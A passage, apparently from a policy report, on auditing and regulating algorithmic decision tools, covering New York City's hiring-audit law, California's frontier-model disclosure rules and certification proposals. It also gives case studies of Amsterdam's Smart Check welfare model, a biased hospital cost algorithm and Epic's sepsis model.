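The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 45/55, or about 0.82.

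This can miss the bias that matters most to applicants. An employer might receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and interview only the 100 people with the highest scores. If 80 of those are men and 20 are women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the ratio of women's to men's rates of scoring above the median could still be 0.82. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

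In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on 391 employers' websites. They found audits from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above four-fifths.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to disclose that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law does not cover, or is breaking the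 law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers' discretion may also explain why the published ratios were so good. A company whose tool scores badly has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover the tool, or to stop using it. The law worked if the company stopped using the tool, but the published audits do not show which happened, so they provide very little evidence about hiring tools in general.

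In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools and found the enforcement ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in the first two years. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

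Relying on complaints works especially poorly for this law because applicants usually learn from the employer's required notice that software screened them. An employer that doesn't post the notice is therefore unlikely to attract a complaint.

None of these problems is technical, since auditors could calculate the ratios easily and the employers or their suppliers had the data. The city could fix much of the law by requiring every large employer to declare which screening tools it uses and to explain why it considers any of them exempt. An inspector could then check a random sample of the explanations. The AI Act partly does this. A provider that considers its hiring or credit system too minor to count as high-risk must document its reasons, and it cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people, as most tools that rank applicants do.

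### Disclosure, audits and certificates

The state laws on frontier models are less exposed to null compliance because coverage depends largely on revenue and computing power, which a company cannot easily redefine. But SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, so a developer can make its commitments vague and therefore harder to violate.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend this approach. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may act too late. Under "trust but verify", companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and governments check what they say. Disclosure also gives legislators the evidence they need to write better rules later. (One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group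 has joined OpenAI.)

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but so far California relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue, while a company that reveals little avoids this disadvantage.

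Compulsory audits would reduce the advantage of not disclosing information, as long as the auditors are competent. Illinois has set itself a deadline of 2028, and other states are working out who may audit. California has created a registry, barred unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and provided for working groups to draft standards. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A registry makes it easier to hold auditors to account, but it does not give them methods that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still very difficult to design. If the standards are weak, Illinois could receive a complete set of favourable audits every year and learn little from them.

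Papakonstantinou and colleagues prefer independent certification. They compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, and found that none combined sound governance, independently verified evidence of benefit, and a mark that buyers could recognise. They propose several levels of certificate, with the higher levels requiring proof that a system in use improves people's lives. Their most persuasive precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary standard for data security that became nearly compulsory after large customers began to demand it from suppliers. They accept that AI buyers may care more about price and convenience than about certification, so they want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take certificates into account.

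The comparison with SOC 2 leaves out a difference in buyers' incentives. A company that buys data storage suffers if the data leaks, so it has its own reasons to demand a certificate. A lender that buys a biased credit score may not suffer at all, because the harm falls on rejected applicants, who have no say in which score the lender buys. Certification is therefore more likely to improve security and reliability than fairness, unless the law makes the buyer liable for discrimination.

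An early certification scheme for AI left much open. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes the scheme, which researchers developed with the certification company CertX. The researchers drew on 38 standards, laws and guidelines, identified 95 technical methods for testing AI models, and set 139 objectives. One objective asks applicants to define their own performance metrics, state the results they expect and justify their choice. The certifier can reject a poor justification, but two certified systems may still have passed quite different tests. The scheme had 62 objectives on human oversight and none on fairness, which its designers left for a later version.

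The best remedy depends on the claim. Tests for bias in hiring and lending tools already work well enough for a law to require everyone who uses these tools to publish results, and an agency with inspectors would do more good than a better metric. For hidden objectives in frontier models, a compulsory audit cannot yet provide the assurance a legislator might expect. Seth and Sankarapu propose trials in which outsiders use a protected chip to try to reproduce a developer's evidence from inside the model. If the trials fail, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Legislators could adopt part of that advice now by requiring every audit to state which claims the auditor tested, with what access, and which claims nobody knows how to test.

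## Case reports from welfare offices and hospitals

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. It built Smart Check, a readable model for screening welfare applications, tested it for bias, documented it and left final decisions to employees. The model still appeared to treat groups unequally in live use, and the city dropped it. In American hospitals, one widely used algorithm predicted costs accurately but failed to identify sick Black patients. Another gave so many false warnings that staff could easily learn to ignore it.

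Case reports can show how a failure happened and whether better technical methods would have prevented it, but not how often AI systems fail. Journalists and researchers are more likely to investigate a system that has already harmed someone, and they can study it closely only if its owner hands over the data. Amsterdam is a partial exception, because reporters asked for the files while the city was still confident in its model.

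### A readable model for welfare applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center.

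Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected up to 125 residents to avoid debt collection, since people must repay any excess benefits. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

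The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a kind of additive model. It used 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

To measure fairness, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other metrics for the first version of the model:

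| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were in order, however, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The gap is smaller on the city's metric because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. The last row shows the opposite disparity, with flags more often wrong for Dutch applicants.

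The city made this choice because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the share of wrong flags was a better measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm.

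| Stage | Nationality: who was more often wrongly flagged | Sex: who was more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

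To correct the first model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among people who had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among people who had not, they did the reverse. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities, but they did not try to correct any other gap. Full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other people, did even worse by comparison after the change. The gap in the share of wrong flags also grew, as expected from the theorems on conflicting fairness metrics.

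In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The model was now biased in the opposite direction and flagged more people than the city had wanted.

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the past investigations in the training data had been justified, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of an ordinary application. Suppose that half of the training cases warranted investigation, and that 7% of ordinary applications do. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Among ordinary applications the odds fall to

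1.27 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096

or a risk of about 9%. To flag only people whose real risk was above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. (This assumes that the people in the training data otherwise resembled ordinary applicants, which is doubtful, because caseworkers had picked them out as suspicious.) Lighthouse Reports also thinks that a higher cut-off would easily have reduced the number of flags.

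Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The pilot wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, as the caseworkers did. One possible reason is that employees decided which flags counted as wrong, and the city admitted these labels were open to interpretation.

Chance could also explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model's underlying error rate were the same for both sexes.

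This may be why accounts of the pilot disagree. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists concluded that it was biased and no better than a caseworker at finding applications that needed checking. Their own accounts differ on whether a person also screened each application during the pilot. If the model fully replaced the old procedure, as Lighthouse Reports states, nobody could compare the two on the same applications, and neither conclusion about which was better is reliable. A longer trial on current applications that caseworkers also screened, with the model's results not yet used in decisions, could have settled whether the model was better and whether it was biased before it affected anyone.

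### Who objected and who defended it

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city employees first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

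According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and several other factors, but went ahead with the pilot. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

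Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. In November 2023 he recommended stopping the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended it, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

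The officials who defended the attempt had good arguments. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, wanted to check only people who needed checking. Until 2007, the department had visited every applicant's home. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city had set out to learn whether the model worked and had not assumed it would. He wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

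Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that by stopping Smart Check, the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on bias among its employees but has postponed it several times. The method that exposed the model's bias would work just as well on the caseworkers, whose decisions affect every applicant.

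### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam made Smart Check unusually easy to audit. It gave journalists several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the journalists know of no earlier audit by journalists that worked this way.

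The journalists had to trust the city, which could have returned false numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. A more practical problem was that the city could not fully reproduce its own analysis. For example, it had lost track of how it had divided the data between training and testing, a gap that better record-keeping would prevent.

Public documentation was less reliable. The Smart Check entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the claims that the model is better than an employee at choosing applications to investigate and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention that the pilot cast doubt on both claims. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, examined the ten largest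 Dutch cities and found their information about algorithms inadequate. All but two missed the legal deadline for answering its records requests.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

An algorithm can also be accurate, and even well calibrated, for the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and attention from nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

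The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the programme was meant to find people with serious health needs. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and trusted the people providing it less.

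The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase overstates what a different algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the software was meant to predict.

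In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, and changed only what each one predicted. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
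| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The model also became better at finding sick patients of any race, and worse only at finding patients with high costs.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This is the clearest success among these cases, although the test used existing records and so does not show how patients fared afterwards.

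Anyone with the health records could have caught this bias before launch by comparing scores with illness for each group. But an auditor would first have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, because the software would have passed an audit that tested it only against that stated target.

### Sepsis warnings that staff have to act on

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells medical records software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several outside validations, including one led by Andrew Wong in 2021, found the model poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged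 from 0.47 to 0.83 on the AUROC scale, where guessing scores 0.5.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Epic had tested the model against an outcome that was not a clinical definition of sepsis. The model also did not transfer well between hospitals.

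Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed faults found by outside testing. It uses a different type of model, learns from a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed both versions through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored higher at every site, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, compared with 95 on the new one.

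Even the better model gives many false warnings. At the University of Michigan, about 41 in every 1,000 visits in the study involved sepsis. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of those cases, the model flagged about 25 of them and missed 16. It also flagged 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163. Only 13% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 20% to 26% at the other three sites.

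The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Across the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each alert that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Software can silence repeated alerts, but this does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Each hospital also has to set its own cut-off. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to flag scores of 14 and above, while Emory, a group of hospitals in Georgia, had to flag scores of 37 and above. At Michigan, a cut-off of 37 would have missed many of the cases that 14 caught. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, which can reveal such differences between populations. They did not measure whether the new model saves lives, and their definition of sepsis counted only patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection, so a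 patient whose sepsis everyone missed would have counted as not having it.

Whether staff can act on an alert depends on much more than the model's accuracy. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, introduced a language model to check clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care (2025)* reports that Penda had earlier built reminders from fixed decision trees into its medical records, but these could not handle the variety of cases its clinicians saw. An early assistant based on a language model led to some qualitative improvements in care, though these do not show how many mistakes it prevented. Penda redesigned the assistant because it had to intervene at important decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts, and because clinicians needed encouragement to use it. The redesign addressed a problem that benchmark scores would not have revealed.

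### How much human review corrects

None of these systems made final decisions by itself. In Amsterdam, one employee was to confirm that a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Employees also had training and written instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much. Under this procedure, the first employee could have stopped a mistaken flag before anyone contacted the applicant. The Algorithm Register entry describes these steps but does not report how often employees overruled the model.

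Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much doctors' judgement corrected the health-cost software. Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have made it 26.9%. The doctors' review therefore removed very little of the bias, which fits the experiments in which people accepted an AI system's mistakes. Sick patients below the 55th percentile did not get this review, because the software never referred them to a doctor.

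Any organisation that records its scores and decisions could make this comparison to see whether its reviewers change outcomes or just approve the scores. Managers would still have to give reviewers the time and authority to disagree.

### Appeals and rejected purposes

A right of appeal does not help everyone a system harms. If Smart Check flagged an honest applicant and the city later approved the benefit, the applicant would have no refusal to appeal, even though investigators might have gone through their bank statements and delayed the money. A patient the cost software missed would probably never learn that a score existed. Logs and explanations can support an appeal, but the organisation also has to tell people about the score and give someone the power to correct it.

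Henk Kroon, who advises welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study that suggests a right of appeal would not remove such distrust. The prospect of one raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of its use in welfare decisions. An appeal can also correct mistakes, however, which is a reason to offer one even if it does little for trust.

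The Participation Council objected mainly to the purpose of Smart Check, which better reweighting or a higher cut-off would not have changed. De Zwart doubted that a city should judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour at all, much as the Finnish tribunal objected to judging a borrower by the records of groups he belonged to. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions the city had never settled, such as what kinds of profiling are justified.

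The council improved the model by objecting to age as a factor, but the city did not consult it until two years after work had begun, and made the decision alone. If the city had first asked recipients which problem they wanted solved, the project might have been different. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more concerned that benefits did not keep up with the cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone flagged by mistake might then get a letter about a benefit they could not claim, which would do far less harm than an investigation.
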